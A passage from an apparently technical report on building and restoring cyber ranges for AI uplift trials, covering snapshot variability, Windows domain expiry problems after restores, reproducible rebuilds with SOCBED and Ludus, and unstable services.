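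Regular checkpoints could also settle some of the questions that the Tularosa records leave open, such as whether the machine that seemed to crash at 10:16 was faulty. With a checkpoint from 10:15, staff could have repeated the attack ten times on the restored network and then ten times on another participant's copy. Emulab's "time travel" works this way and doesn't force later runs to match the first, so repeated runs can show how often the machine crashes.

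### Why identical clones run at different speeds

The Emulab team also measured how much background work slows down a virtual machine. They repeated the 237-millisecond calculation without checkpoints while the management system on the same physical server did small jobs. Listing the contents of a folder added 5 to 7 milliseconds. Listing the server's virtual machines added 130 milliseconds, more than half the calculation's normal duration.

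These servers had a single processor each, and a modern server with dozens of processor cores would handle the load much better. But virtual machines still compete in the same way whenever they need more processor time in total than their server has. Each then has to wait, and how long it waits depends on what the others are doing.

Clones also compete for storage. Emulab could start a machine before its whole disk had been copied from the file server, and copy the rest in the background. After four rounds of saving and restoring, this cut the starting time from over 150 seconds to about 35. But during the background copying, a program that wrote a large file took 19 per cent longer, and its writing speed dropped by 45 per cent. A participant who starts work during the copying therefore has a slower target than one who starts after it.

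A clone's disk can get faster with use. Burtsev and colleagues found that writing long files to a new copy-on-write disk was 17 per cent slower than writing to an ordinary one, because the software had to keep updating its index of changed blocks. On a disk that had been in use for a while, the difference was within 2 per cent. If staff rehearse on some clones and not others, the rehearsed ones may be slightly faster.

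Operators can finish copying the disks before the session and put equal numbers of participants from both arms on each server. These steps are not enough if AI assistance adds load. An AI system can issue commands much faster than a person can type them, so assisted participants may keep their hosts busier. On a shared server, the extra work would also slow the unassisted participants, and the trial would overstate the uplift. Reserving a fixed share of the processors and storage for each clone prevents most of this slowdown.

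Xen, the hypervisor that Burtsev and colleagues used, records how long each virtual machine was ready to run but had to wait for a processor. Staff can save these figures for every host and session to check whether one arm had slower machines than the other.

### Crate: 134 runs from one snapshot

The Swedish Defence Research Agency has used its cyber range, Crate, for exercises and technical tests since 2008. Software builds the virtual machines from a written description. The operators can then adjust the network by hand, take a snapshot and restore it later.

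*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) used Crate to test programs that defend a network without human help. The network had 37 machines, most running Windows. An automated attacker called Lore spent two hours trying to take over machines, while the defending program could shut them down or cut them off from the rest of the network.

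The researchers collected 134 such runs and started each from the same saved state. They waited half an hour after every restore for the network to settle. At two and a half hours each, the runs add up to two weeks of continuous operation, including 67 hours of waiting.

They also avoided the main weakness of the GAMBiT design, where the treatment changed with the date. Before each run, they randomly chose the defending program, the attacker's strategy, whether simulated employees were active and which of three minor machines to remove. Any slow change in the network over the two weeks was therefore about equally likely to affect every defender.

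One of the "defenders" did nothing, so its runs show how much the results vary when the same attacker attacks the same restored network. The score adds a penalty for each host for as long as the attacker controls it, so it reflects how many hosts fell, how valuable they were and how early they fell. When Lore followed the direct route to its goal, the average score was 2,904 with a standard deviation of 133, just under 5 per cent of the average. When it explored more freely, the average was 11,020 and the standard deviation 826, or 7.5 per cent. Adding simulated employees changed both averages by less than 2 per cent.

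This result is encouraging, although each figure probably rests on only seven or eight runs. Some of the spread comes from Lore's random choices and the removal of the minor machines, so the restored network itself presumably contributed less than 5 to 8 per cent. But two runs can end with the same total score even if a server failed to answer in one of them.

Restoring the snapshots did not fix mistakes that were already in the network. The researchers had meant to install monitoring software on every machine outside the monitoring section, but the machine from which Lore began its attacks never had it, and nobody noticed until the evaluation was over. The defenders could therefore neither see that machine nor shut it down. All of them had the same handicap, so the comparison between them was fair, but the task was harder than the researchers had intended.

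Another fault kept the attacker, Lore, from working properly for a number of runs, and the team attributed its poor results to good defence. They discovered the fault only when they tried the defender that did nothing and it performed very well. From then on, they began each day with an undefended run to confirm that Lore's attacks still succeeded. An uplift trial could use its reference attack in the same way. This check would not have revealed the missing monitoring software, because an undefended attack doesn't depend on it.

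A technical mishap once wiped the entire network. The snapshots survived, but they lacked some later additions, which the team had to restore by hand. If this happens during a trial, participants before and after the repair may have slightly different targets. Nyberg and colleagues recommend keeping up-to-date backups, or an up-to-date written description from which software can rebuild the network.

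### The UK institute's move to virtual machines

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began with small hacking puzzles in containers. When it wanted larger networks, it installed a hypervisor on its own large physical servers to run virtual machines. Ghanem explains that the institute decided against adding tools to its container system to imitate firewalls and separate network segments, because it would still have struggled to run systems other than Linux or to monitor the network realistically. In early 2025 the institute was trying out Proxmox and Vagrant, a tool that creates virtual machines from written descriptions.

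Proxmox has since become part of the institute's published software. Inspect, its open-source framework for testing AI models, runs outside the test environment and sends in the commands the model asks for. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* offers containers for simpler tests and virtual machines on Proxmox for high-risk ones. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions*, a list of add-ons, also includes a version the institute maintains for virtual machines in Amazon's cloud.

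Virtual machines on Proxmox also suit repeated trials because operators can clone them and restore them from snapshots. Another package, Inspect Cyber, encourages evaluators to verify that a task is solvable. UK AISI has used it on ranges that simulate company networks, including Active Directory, Microsoft's software for managing Windows domains. The security company SpecterOps designed and built the ranges for the institute's research on multi-step attacks, as the institute acknowledges in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

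In tests reported in 2026, UK AISI gave each model ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a range that simulates a company network and takes 32 steps to compromise. A version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of its ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. With so few attempts, one faulty clone can change a model's success rate by ten percentage points.

Leftovers from an earlier attempt can distort such a comparison in the other direction. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model used the progress another had already made on a target, which saved it time and money.

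### What cloning duplicates by mistake

An exact copy also duplicates things that should be unique. Computers need unpredictable numbers for encryption keys and login session identifiers. The software that supplies these numbers keeps an internal state in memory and updates it with unpredictable events, such as the timing of mouse movements. A full snapshot includes this state, so two machines that resume from it can produce the same "random" numbers.

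In *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (2010), Ristenpart and Yilek showed that this happens with ordinary programs. They opened a web browser in a virtual machine, took a snapshot, and visited one website. Then they restored the snapshot and visited another. In all three trials, Firefox sent both sites the same secret number, from which the browser and the site derive the key that protects their connection. Moving the mouse 100 pixels after the restore was enough to prevent this. Ristenpart and Yilek did not test disk-only snapshots but thought these particular weaknesses would not occur with them.

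Four years later, Everspaugh and colleagues found the same fault in operating systems. In one test, they took snapshots when Linux had little fresh randomness stored. After every restore on the VMware hypervisor, Linux repeated its earlier random output for the full 30 seconds of the test. On Windows 7, at least a quarter of one generator's numbers recurred from one restore to the next, even when the researchers sampled it for more than half an hour.

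This repetition does little harm when each participant has an isolated network, and it even makes the clones more alike. It becomes a problem when the same attacker works on two copies. If a login session was already open when the operators took the snapshot, its identifier is valid in every clone. A participant who gets a restored network on the second day, or an AI agent that keeps notes from one attempt to the next, could reuse that identifier.

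Operators can also create duplicates within a single network, for instance by making a dozen sales computers from one saved machine. The sample configuration in NSRC's *Proxmox VM lab* shows that Proxmox records a separate machine identifier and network-card address for each virtual machine, but the software inside has its own identifiers. FOSDEM's *#snapsafety*, a talk at a conference of open-source developers, notes that two clones with the same network configuration can interfere with each other if they are on the same network. Each host in a network therefore needs its own address, while the corresponding hosts in different participants' networks should have the same one.

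Engineers have fixed part of the problem, largely because cloud companies start many machines from one snapshot to save time. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) proposes two mechanisms, one of which is a generation ID, a random 128-bit number that the hypervisor changes every time a machine resumes from a snapshot. The operating system can detect from this change that it is running in a copy. Donenfeld (2022) proposed that Linux respond by restarting its random number generator, and Linux adopted the method.

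Even with the repair, other random number generators and machine identifiers remain identical after cloning, as Chalios (2022) points out in *#snapsafe*. The slides for the FOSDEM talk *#snapsafety* (2024) call the mechanism "slightly racy", since a program may request a random number before the operating system has reacted to the change.

Once the generators restart, the clones also begin to differ in ways that an attacker may notice. As a defence, operating systems place the parts of a program at random positions in memory each time it starts, and some attacks work only with certain arrangements. A program that was running when the operators took the snapshot has the same arrangement in every clone, but one that starts later gets a new arrangement. Everspaugh and colleagues saw no repeated outputs from the generator that Linux used to choose these positions in 50 restores on VMware or 10,000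 on Xen.

If a service has restarted since the restore, two participants can therefore attack it on clones of the same snapshot and get different results by chance. After a disk-only restore, this applies to every program on the network. One successful run of the reference attack does not show how often it would fail, so the operators would have to run it on several freshly restored clones and count the failures.

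## A Windows domain restored weeks later: what the clock breaks

The Tularosa sessions took place over 14 months, so a network snapshot saved before the first session would have been more than a year old by the last. On a Windows domain, age alone can change what an attacker can do, because logins, passwords, certificates and licences all depend on the date.

An example domain has a domain controller, a file server and two workstations. The servers run Windows Server 2025 and the workstations run Windows 11 Enterprise, all on free evaluation licences with default settings. On day 0, the operators set every password, activate the licences and save all four machines. They restore a copy for one participant on day 1, for another on day 50 and for a third on day 190.

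The date on the restored machines depends on the kind of snapshot. After a disk-only restore, each machine boots and reads its simulated hardware clock, which normally follows the physical server's clock, so it has the correct date. After a restore that includes memory, the machine continues from the saved time until a time server or the hypervisor corrects it. The table assumes that all the clocks have the correct date.

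| | Default limit | Day 1 | Day 50 | Day 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User passwords | 42 days | Accepted | Expired | Expired |
| Machine passwords | Replaced every 30 days | No change | Hosts replace them after starting | Hosts replace them after starting |
| Web certificate on the file server | Chosen by the issuer; here 90 days | Valid | Valid | Browser warning |
| Workstation evaluation licence | 90 days | Valid | Valid | Black desktop, hourly shutdown |
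| Server evaluation licence | 180 days | Valid | Valid | Expiry warning, hourly shutdown |

### Kerberos and its five minutes

Windows domains use a login protocol called Kerberos, which avoids sending passwords over the network. When an employee logs in, the workstation derives a key from the password, encrypts the current time with it and sends the result to the domain controller. The controller has the same key, so it can decrypt the message and compare the time with its own clock. If the two times are close enough, it issues a ticket, which the workstation uses to get tickets for particular services, such as the file server. The workstation adds a new encrypted timestamp whenever it uses a ticket.

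Timestamps in login messages prevent an attacker from recording a message and sending it again later. Microsoft's *Maximum tolerance for computer clock synchronization* gives the default tolerance as five minutes. The page was written for Windows 10, but the limit is part of the domain's default policy, and the domain controller enforces it.

Kerberos therefore needs clocks to agree, but not to be correct. Four hosts all set to day 0 can log in to one another on day 190. Logins can fail when some clocks change and others don't. Microsoft's guide *Virtualizing domain controllers with Hyper-V* recommends switching off time synchronization between the physical server and a virtual controller. A Microsoft developer's blog post, *Resolving Issues After Applying Hyper-V Snapshot*, recommends switching it on for other machines in the domain, because waiting for their clocks to catch up after every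 restore became "unbearable".

After a full restore on day 50, operators who follow both pieces of advice could have a controller with its clock set to day 0 and workstations with theirs set to day 50, a difference of 14,400 times the tolerance. Until the clocks agree, a participant with the correct password may get an error about the time.

If the participant's Kali machine has today's date and the target has the snapshot's date, any tool that uses Kerberos may report that the clocks are too far apart. An experienced attacker will probably recognize the message, and an AI system can explain it, but a novice without AI might lose an hour. That hour would count as uplift in the trial, although an oversight in the range caused it.

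Tickets also expire, by default after ten hours. If an administrator was logged in when the operators took a full snapshot on day 0, and after the restore the clock jumps to day 50, the administrator's tickets are weeks out of date. Windows can usually get new ones without asking for the password again, unless the password has expired too.

### The planted password

Suppose the attack path begins with a note on a workstation containing a sales employee's username and password, which open a folder on the file server. A participant on day 1 can use them to read the folder, but when another participant tries them on day 50, the domain controller rejects the login because the password has expired.

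Microsoft's *Maximum password age*, which covers Windows 10 and 11, gives the default domain policy's limit as 42 days. AWS lists the same default for the Microsoft directories it manages for customers. Restoring the snapshot again doesn't fix an expired password, because it brings back the same password with the same date.

At a Windows login screen, a participant can choose a new password and continue, but one working over the network from a Kali machine may get only an error. In *Server 2025 Domain Controllers and Password Expiration Loops*, a Microsoft moderator replying to the forum user Allquestions (2026) describes a fault that can make the login screen misleading too. It affects Server 2025 controllers that lack an August 2025 update. If the new password breaks the domain's rules, Windows may show a message that the password "cannot be changed at this time" without mentioning the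 rules. A participant could reasonably conclude that the account is unusable.

The participant on day 1 only has to find the note, while the one on day 50 also has to realize that an expired password is still useful and find a way to replace it. Designers who want to test those extra steps should include them for every participant.

The simulated employees have the same problem. The operators set all the passwords on day 0, so they expire together. On day 50, the scripts that imitate the employees enter the old passwords, get a prompt for new ones and stop. The employees' activity disappears from the network, and any step of the attack path that depends on an employee being logged in may become impossible.

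A trial with 20 participants, at two a week, lasts ten weeks. The first 12 would attack the network as designed, and the last eight would attack a version with expired passwords. In a two-day session, the planted password could work on the first day and be expired on the second. Passwords may also expire sooner than the operators expect, because the 42 days start when they set the password, not when they take the snapshot. If they created the accounts three weeks before the snapshot, the passwords would expire three weeks after it.

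A reference attack on day 1 would not reveal any of this. The operators could find the fault before the trial by restoring a spare copy, setting its clocks to the date of the last planned session and running the reference attack on it.

### Why one host should not go back alone

Each computer in a domain has its own account and password, which it uses to set up a protected connection to the domain controller. By default, the computer replaces this password every 30 days (Singh, 2009, *Machine Account Password Process*). *Windows Server 2025 maximum age for machine account passwords*, a US military security rule, confirms that this default still applies to Server 2025.

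Machine passwords don't expire the way user passwords do, because the computer starts the change and the controller doesn't require it. A computer that has been switched off for three months can still connect, and replaces its password after it starts. So if the operators restore all four hosts on day 50, the controller and the other machines still have matching passwords from day 0. The machines soon replace them, and the participant normally notices nothing.

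Now suppose the operators leave the domain running between participants and restore only the workstation that the last participant damaged. On day 30, this workstation had replaced password A with password B, and the controller recorded the change. When the operators restore the workstation on day 50, it goes back to password A, but the controller still has B.

This doesn't always break the connection. According to Singh, Windows keeps the previous password and can fall back on it, but two computers may be unable to communicate once they are more than two password changes apart. By day 190 the workstation would have made six changes. The margin may be smaller in practice. The developer who wrote Microsoft's blog post could no longer log in with a domain account after restoring a machine to a snapshot about a month old, which leaves time for perhaps one change.

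The error message was "The trust relationship between this workstation and the primary domain failed." In a trial, a participant would see it even after entering a valid username and password. Microsoft's *Active Directory has a newer password value than the client device* lists restoring an old snapshot among the causes. Repairing the trust relationship requires a domain administrator's credentials and a restart, so staff would have to interrupt the session.

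Windows can also generate a local administrator password for each machine and store a copy in the domain. Restoring one machine can cause the same mismatch between its password and the stored copy. Microsoft's *Windows 11 Enterprise*, the download page for version 25H2, lists "image rollback detection" for these passwords as a new feature.

Restoring all the hosts together normally prevents such mismatches, but a fault in Server 2025 could still break the trust between workstations and the domain. In the forum thread *Server 2025 Domain Controllers* (2025), administrators reported workstations that lost this trust after 30 days. According to the moderator who replied to Allquestions, computers running Windows 11 22H2 and 23H2 changed their passwords locally without updating the domain's record. A domain with this fault could start correctly on day 50, then lose its trust relationships as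 soon as the workstations replaced their old passwords, while a participant was working. Windows 11 24H2 does not have the problem.

### Rolling back a domain controller

Larger ranges often have two domain controllers, which copy changes to each other. Each controller numbers its changes in order, and its partner records the highest number it has received. Microsoft gives an example of what happens when operators restore only one controller.

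The first controller has reached change number 2000 when the operators take a snapshot. It then adds 100 users, which brings it to 2100, and the second controller copies them. When the operators restore the snapshot, the first controller goes back to 2000 and loses those 100 users. It then adds 150 different users and reaches 2150. The second controller's records show that it already has everything up to 2100, so it requests only later changes. It receives 50 of the new users and never gets the other 100. It also still has the 100 users that the first controller lost.

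Neither controller reports an error. Microsoft's *Safely virtualizing Active Directory Domain Services (AD DS)* lists missing accounts and missing password changes as the most common symptoms. A participant's correct password would work or fail depending on which controller answered.

If the restored controller's numbers are still below 2100 when the partner requests changes, Windows can detect the rollback. It then stops the controller from exchanging changes and pauses the service that handles logins, which protects the data but disables part of the target.

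Windows Server 2012 introduced a better safeguard, based on the generation identifier that a hypervisor changes when it restores a snapshot. Microsoft's *Virtualized Domain Controller Architecture* explains that the controller keeps a copy of the identifier in its database and compares it with the current value at every boot and before every update. If they differ, the controller gives its database a new identity. The partner has no record of changes under that identity, so it requests them all. The controller also discards its reserve of numbers for new accounts, to avoid issuing the same number twice. After a restore from a suspended state, operators have to restart the directory service before it requests a new reserve.

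The safeguard works well for a company but can undo a reset. In the example, the second controller would copy the 100 lost users back to the first. If a participant had created those accounts, restoring one controller would remove them only until the next exchange, so the trial would still have carry-over.

Restoring both controllers together removes the carry-over but creates another problem. A controller that detects a restore also refreshes SYSVOL, a shared folder of policy files and login scripts, from its partner. If both have just been restored, each waits for the other and neither has the authoritative copy. Microsoft's *Safely Virtualizing DFSR* (2013) warns that SYSVOL then stops replicating. Microsoft's *Authoritative Restore of SYSVOL after Deallocation of Azure DCs* describes the same failure in isolated labs whose owners had only switched off their cloud machines to save money.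 Releasing the machines also changes the identifier. The manual repair was needed so often that it was turned into a script.

*The Active Directory VM Generation-ID, part 4* (Nobel, 2025) suggests another solution for isolated labs. Operators disable the driver that reads the identifier, restart the controllers, then shut down all the machines and save them together. When the machines are restored, the controllers start from matching records and don't attempt a repair. Operators must never restore one controller alone afterwards, because nothing would detect the rollback.

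Microsoft advises against using snapshots of domain controllers, and against keeping a domain controller suspended for longer than the domain keeps its records of deleted objects. The advice is meant for companies, where a restored controller has to rejoin a network that has changed since the snapshot. An isolated range can restore the whole network together, so most of the objection doesn't apply. The time limit still matters if the range has two controllers and uses the real date, because on day 190 their last exchange of changes will be more than six months old.

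### Certificates and licences

A certificate lets a computer check a server's identity before opening a secure connection, and it is valid only between two dates. If the file server's web page has a 90-day certificate that starts on day 0, the page loads normally on days 1 and 50. On day 190 the browser displays a warning. A participant can usually click past the warning, but a simulated employee's script may stop.

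The evaluation licences have also expired by then. According to Microsoft, workstation licences last 90 days. After that, the desktop turns black, Windows displays a notice that the system is not genuine, and the computer shuts down every hour. Server licences last 180 days (Microsoft, *Windows Server 2025*). Kosuru (2026), in *Does Windows Server Evaluation officially shut down every hour*, quotes an expired server's log entry about hourly shutdowns. According to the accepted answer, the shutdowns do occur, but Microsoft has no separate public page about them.

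In an eight-hour session on day 190, each of the four hosts could shut down seven times, each time staying off until staff or the hypervisor restarted it. New domain logins fail while the domain controller is off. Participants lose their connections and may well think a defender has noticed them.

An isolated range can have problems much earlier, because Microsoft requires evaluation servers to activate over the internet within ten days to avoid automatic shutdowns. If operators saved the network before activating the server, they would restore an unactivated server every time, and from day 11 its clock would be past the deadline. Buying licences is simpler than renewing the evaluation period, which administrators can do up to six times, according to the accepted answer to Kosuru.

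### Freezing the clock, letting it run or rebuilding

Operators can set every clock to the morning of day 0 after each restore and let them run from there. All the passwords are then new, the certificates and licences are valid, and an email that mentions yesterday's meeting is from the day after it. The operators have to stop the hosts from following the physical server's clock, give the range its own time server, as each Tularosa network had, and set the participant's Kali machine to the same time.

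Setting the domain's clock back to the snapshot date makes every session appear in the logs on the same day, while screen recordings and other records made outside the range show the real date. Staff must record the exact difference between the two clocks for each session, or they can't match a command with its effect on the target. Participants who notice the old date may suspect a trick.

Secure connections to outside services can also fail. If a service renewed its certificate on day 30, a host whose clock is set to day 0 will reject the certificate as not yet valid. If the AI window runs on the Kali machine, this could cut off access to the AI system, which would affect only the assisted arm. The window should therefore run on a separate computer with the real date. Freezing the clock also stops an evaluation licence from expiring, and this may breach the licence's terms.

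The second option is to let the clocks follow the real date and switch off expiry before taking the snapshot. Setting the maximum password age to 0 stops user passwords from expiring. This is fairly realistic, since Microsoft no longer includes password expiry in its recommended security settings. Operators can also stop machines from replacing their passwords. Microsoft's *Domain member* generally advises against this, because it gives attackers more time to work out a password, but makes an exception for machines that start every session from the same read-only image. Operators also need long-lived certificates and paid licences.

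With a running clock, outside connections work and new log entries are timed correctly, but the logs have a gap. On day 190, the employees' last emails and logins are more than six months old. Microsoft tells administrators to look for such gaps as a sign that someone has restored an old snapshot, and a participant could draw the same conclusion. The hosts may also run missed scheduled jobs as soon as they start. Operators can switch off only the time limits they know about, so this option needs the most testing.

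Rebuilding the network shortly before each session gives it new passwords, certificates and evaluation periods, and the right date. But rebuilding takes time and depends on software and services that may have changed since the last build. In August 2023, Jakub_Pavlat (2023) reported in *Why is a fresh Enterprise Evaluation installation license expired?* that new evaluation copies of Windows 10 and 11 had expired on installation because the activation server refused them. Another user tried 15 times in one day, using an image that had worked two weeks earlier. The same images later worked again, but any session planned for those days would have had no working workstations.

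Updates can also change how a rebuilt domain behaves. Washington State University's *Sysprep Required for Windows Imaging* warns that, since August and September 2025, updated Windows 11 and Server 2025 machines may fail to log in if they were cloned without Sysprep, Microsoft's tool for removing a machine's identity before copying. Operators who had cloned both workstations this way from one saved machine could restore their old snapshot without trouble but find that a new build from the same instructions no longer worked.

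For an isolated range, freezing the clock is probably the best choice, because it is the only option that preserves both the saved machines and the age of everything on them. If the hosts need live outside services, a running clock with expiry switched off is more practical. Rebuilding makes sense when operators can show that each new build behaves like the last.

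## Rebuilding a network from code and testing it: SOCBED

Operators who rebuild their network during a trial need to know that each new build behaves like the last. In *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments*, Uetz, Hemminghaus and colleagues (2021) tested this on SOCBED, a small simulated company network that anyone can build from published files. The German team wanted researchers to be able to regenerate realistic security logs themselves instead of relying on a few old datasets.

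The network has Windows desktop computers, a web and mail server, a log server, two routers and a Kali machine that runs scripted attacks. Its domain controller runs Samba, a free alternative to Microsoft's domain controller software. The whole network can run on a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

### From files to a running network

A build starts with base images, which are operating systems installed without any customization. SOCBED creates them with a program called Packer, which starts an empty virtual machine, runs the operating system's installer with settings from a file, and saves the result.

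The machine definitions come next. SpecterOps' *Of Course We Built a WSUS Ludus Lab* (2026) has a typical example, written for Ludus, a current tool for building ranges. It defines one workstation in 16 lines, which give its name, its base image (Windows 11, version 23H2), its network segment and address, 4 GB of memory, two processors, the domain it belongs to, and two "roles". A Windows server in the same file has almost the same 16 lines, with a different name, image and address.

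A role is a reusable list of configuration steps, such as installing a program, creating an account or changing a setting. Ansible, which both SOCBED and Ludus use, connects to each machine and carries out the steps. The designers also add their deliberate weaknesses at this stage. The order in which machines are rebuilt can matter. According to SOCBED's instructions, rebuilding the log server after the other machines causes the loss of critical functions, presumably because the other machines still have settings for the old log server.

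Finally, SOCBED includes unit tests, which check small pieces of its code, and system tests, which start all the machines and check their configuration, the scripted attacks, the logging and the clocks. The build takes three to five hours, and the system tests take up to another hour.

The build scripts also save a snapshot of every machine, and each session starts from these snapshots, so SOCBED's users rarely have to rebuild them. Some building still happens in every session, because the Windows desktops are copies of one saved machine and restart twice at the beginning to change their names and join the domain.

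### Simulated employees with a seed

SOCBED's simulated employees browse the web, exchange emails and move files. The program behind each employee switches between states, such as browsing and being idle, and chooses its next action with a pseudo-random number generator. The generator's output looks random but is determined entirely by a starting number, the seed. Uetz and colleagues include each desktop's identifier in its seed, so employees behave differently from one another, but each makes the same choices in every run.

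This greatly reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the problem of an employee opening a file at 10:05 in one clone and at 10:40 in another. The seed determines what the program does next, but the same action can still take longer in one clone than in another. For example, the browsing program waits for a page to load before it follows a link. If each page takes one second longer to load on a busy server, an employee who visits 500 pages in a day will finish more than eight minutes late.

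The choices can also change on the live internet, because the same random number may select a different link if a website adds one to its front page. SOCBED can therefore serve its websites from inside the simulated network, which makes the browsing less realistic but easier to repeat. Attackers also affect the employees, who open any attachment they receive. Once a participant sends one, activity on that network should differ from activity on the others.

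### Forty runs on two laptops

To test SOCBED, Uetz and colleagues repeated a small experiment many times. They wanted to know whether a recommended logging configuration for Windows computers would reveal more of an attack than the default one. The attack had nine steps, from probing the web server to installing a hidden program that would give the attacker access later.

The team built SOCBED from scratch on a Dell laptop and an Apple laptop, then ran the attack ten times with each logging configuration on each laptop, for 40 runs in all. Every run began from the snapshots. The attack started after 15 minutes, with three minutes between steps, and after an hour the team collected the logs and reset the machines.

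The main result was that detection software raised an alert for four of the nine steps in every run with default logging, and for six in every run with the recommended configuration.

The number of alerts did vary slightly between runs. The web server attack caused about 124, give or take one or two, and opening the malicious attachment caused five or six. When the team ran these two steps more times, they found small but statistically significant differences in alert counts between the laptops. They suspect that slight differences in performance made the program inspecting network traffic miss more packets on one laptop than on the other. The program reported missing between 0.001 and 0.3 per cent of packets. Background entries in the Windows logs varied much more between runs, even though every machine started from the same snapshot and every action was scripted.

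This is good evidence that a coarse result can be stable while the details change. An uplift trial also has coarse results, such as whether a participant reached a certain server. But the experiment measured what the detection software flagged, not whether the attack worked. Three of the nine steps never raised an alert with either configuration, so the alert counts can't show whether those steps succeeded every time.

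The 40 runs also came from only two complete builds. Within each set of ten, the team restored the same build, so the experiment tested restoring more than rebuilding. It doesn't show what happens when somebody runs the same scripts a year later.

### How the same files build different networks

SOCBED's maintainers have repeatedly had to repair builds broken by outside changes, according to the release notes reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of socbed*. Download addresses changed, signing keys needed replacing and certificates expired. After moving to a newer version of Windows 10, the maintainers also had to repair one of the scripted attacks. If that attack had been a step in a trial's attack path, participants before and after the Windows change would have had different targets.

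The usual protection is to "pin" every program to an exact version. SOCBED originally did this throughout, but later stopped pinning the packages on the attacking machine. That machine runs Kali Linux, which continuously replaces its packages and removes old ones from its main download site, so builds that asked for the old versions failed. The maintainers accepted slightly different tools to keep the build working.

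A trial should make the opposite choice, because staff will notice a failed build and lose a morning to it, whereas a build with different tools can affect the results without anyone noticing.

Operators can avoid both problems by keeping their own copies of everything the build downloads, as Uetz and colleagues recommend. They can find any download they missed by building once with the internet disconnected.

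A checksum can show that a file has changed even if its name has not. SOCBED's users download Windows themselves, calculate the file's checksum and enter it in the build settings. This catches later changes to the file, but two laboratories that downloaded different versions of Windows would each enter a different checksum and wouldn't detect the mismatch, so a trial needs one recorded checksum that every build must match.

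Rebuilding a container rarely gives exactly the same result. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, took 2,000 software projects with build files for Docker, a widely used container system, and tried to build each one twice in a row. Only 1,123 built. Of those, 30 gave identical results both times, and another 209 did once the timestamps were standardized. The other 79 per cent of the projects that built still differed, often in their logs or temporary files.

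An attacker would never notice most of these differences, so identical files are a stricter standard than a trial needs. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) distinguish this standard from two looser ones. The first requires the rebuilt image to have the same components in the same versions, and the second requires only that it builds without an error. A target must meet at least the first of these, with every version matching exactly, because suppliers often fix a weakness in a minor update.

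Ludus packages a range's configuration with a list of pinned role versions. Applying the same package twice can still produce different ranges, because pinning a role fixes only its instructions, and one of them may be to install the latest version of a program. Ludus' *Blueprints* therefore goes too far in saying that applying a package "always produces the same range". When operators export a package to another installation, Ludus downloads the pinned roles again and leaves out base images and any roles the operators wrote themselves.

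Researchers who rent a finished range depend on its provider for all of it. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker on a commercial training network with 27 flags. Eight of one model's ten runs ended with at most one flag because connections dropped or tools froze. The provider had also closed another of its environments, so nobody can repeat the earlier research that used it.

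### Rebuilding or restoring

Building SOCBED takes three to five hours, so building it separately for 20 participants, one after another, would take 60 to 100 hours. Starting 20 sessions from snapshots, at about five minutes each, takes less than two hours. The difference between building and starting from a snapshot is smaller with containers. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents assemble ranges from containers with known weaknesses. Starting a range and attacking it once to check it took 16 minutes on average.

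Build files are much easier to inspect than snapshots. A colleague can read them, and version-control software records who changed which line and when. An altered setting is hard to find in a 40 GB saved disk unless someone knows where to look.

Errors also build up differently when a network is restored from a saved baseline than when it is rebuilt from code. An operator might restore the network, repair a login by hand and save a new baseline. After five such repairs by three people, nobody may be able to explain how the network reached its current state. A rebuild removes any repair that wasn't added to the files, but it can bring in five months of changes by outside suppliers.

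For most trials, the best plan is to build the network once, test it, save it and restore that copy for every participant. Staff can keep rebuilding it on a spare server to check that the build files still work, as the SOCBED team did every night. If they lose the saved copy, they can then build a new one from files that worked recently, though they should compare its test results with the old ones before using it.

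Ludus supports this way of working. According to Ludus' *Testing mode*, one command saves the machines and cuts them off from the internet, and another restores them afterwards. Testing mode also changes the wallpaper on Windows machines from red to green, which designers of a realistic company network would want to switch off.

### Services that behave differently each time

A service is a program that waits for requests, such as a web or mail server. It may behave differently from one copy of the network to another, even when its files are the same in each. One cause is a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two events happens first.

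Suppose a web application waits ten seconds for its database when it starts. In most clones the database is ready after nine seconds. On a crowded server it takes eleven, and the application shows an error page until someone restarts it. If the attack path begins at that application's login page, the participant whose clone runs on that server can't begin. Operators can prevent this by having the application keep trying to reach the database until it connects.

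According to Ecosyste.ms, a configuration error on one SOCBED router occasionally cut the whole network off from the internet, and the traffic inspection program sometimes crashed until the maintainers gave its machine more memory. The *LME Role Validation Experiment* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists similar problems on a range built with Ludus, including installations that time out and monitoring programs that fail to register with their server.

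A test can also fail when the network is working correctly, and SOCBED's instructions label some tests "unstable" for this reason. A race condition in the attack tests sometimes made them fail, and one test could fail on monitors larger than 27 inches because the terminal window was the wrong size. Staff who see many false alarms may start to ignore failures caused by real faults in the network.

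Background traffic adds more variation. Windows Update produced three of the 20 most frequent types of log entry in the SOCBED experiment. An update that downloads during a session competes with the participant's traffic, and installing it could remove a weakness the designers planted. Uetz and colleagues recommend disabling internet access when such variation would harm an experiment.

Some services also crash after a failed attack. Because a program's memory layout can differ between clones, the same attack may let one participant in and crash the service for another. The second participant loses only some time if the service restarts automatically, but otherwise can't get in that way for the rest of the session.

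Real services also crash like this, so designers may not want to prevent it. They can set the same restart rule on every copy, record each crash, and decide before the trial when staff will step in. The restart rule can change the measured uplift. If participants with AI try more attacks per hour, they will also crash more services, so leaving crashed services down will hurt their results more.

### Weaknesses in containers

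A weakness may not behave the same way in a container as on a full virtual machine. Nakata and Otsuka (2020), in *Evaluation of Vulnerability Reproducibility in Container-Based Cyber Range*, compared containers with virtual machines using Metasploitable 2 and 3, practice systems with many deliberate weaknesses. They copied the virtual machines' files into containers, then scanned both versions with four tools.

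They measured agreement as the number of findings common to both versions divided by the number found in either. The result was 99.3 per cent, although the paper's conclusion gives 99.7. They also ran 21 modules from a standard attack toolkit, and all behaved the same way on both versions.

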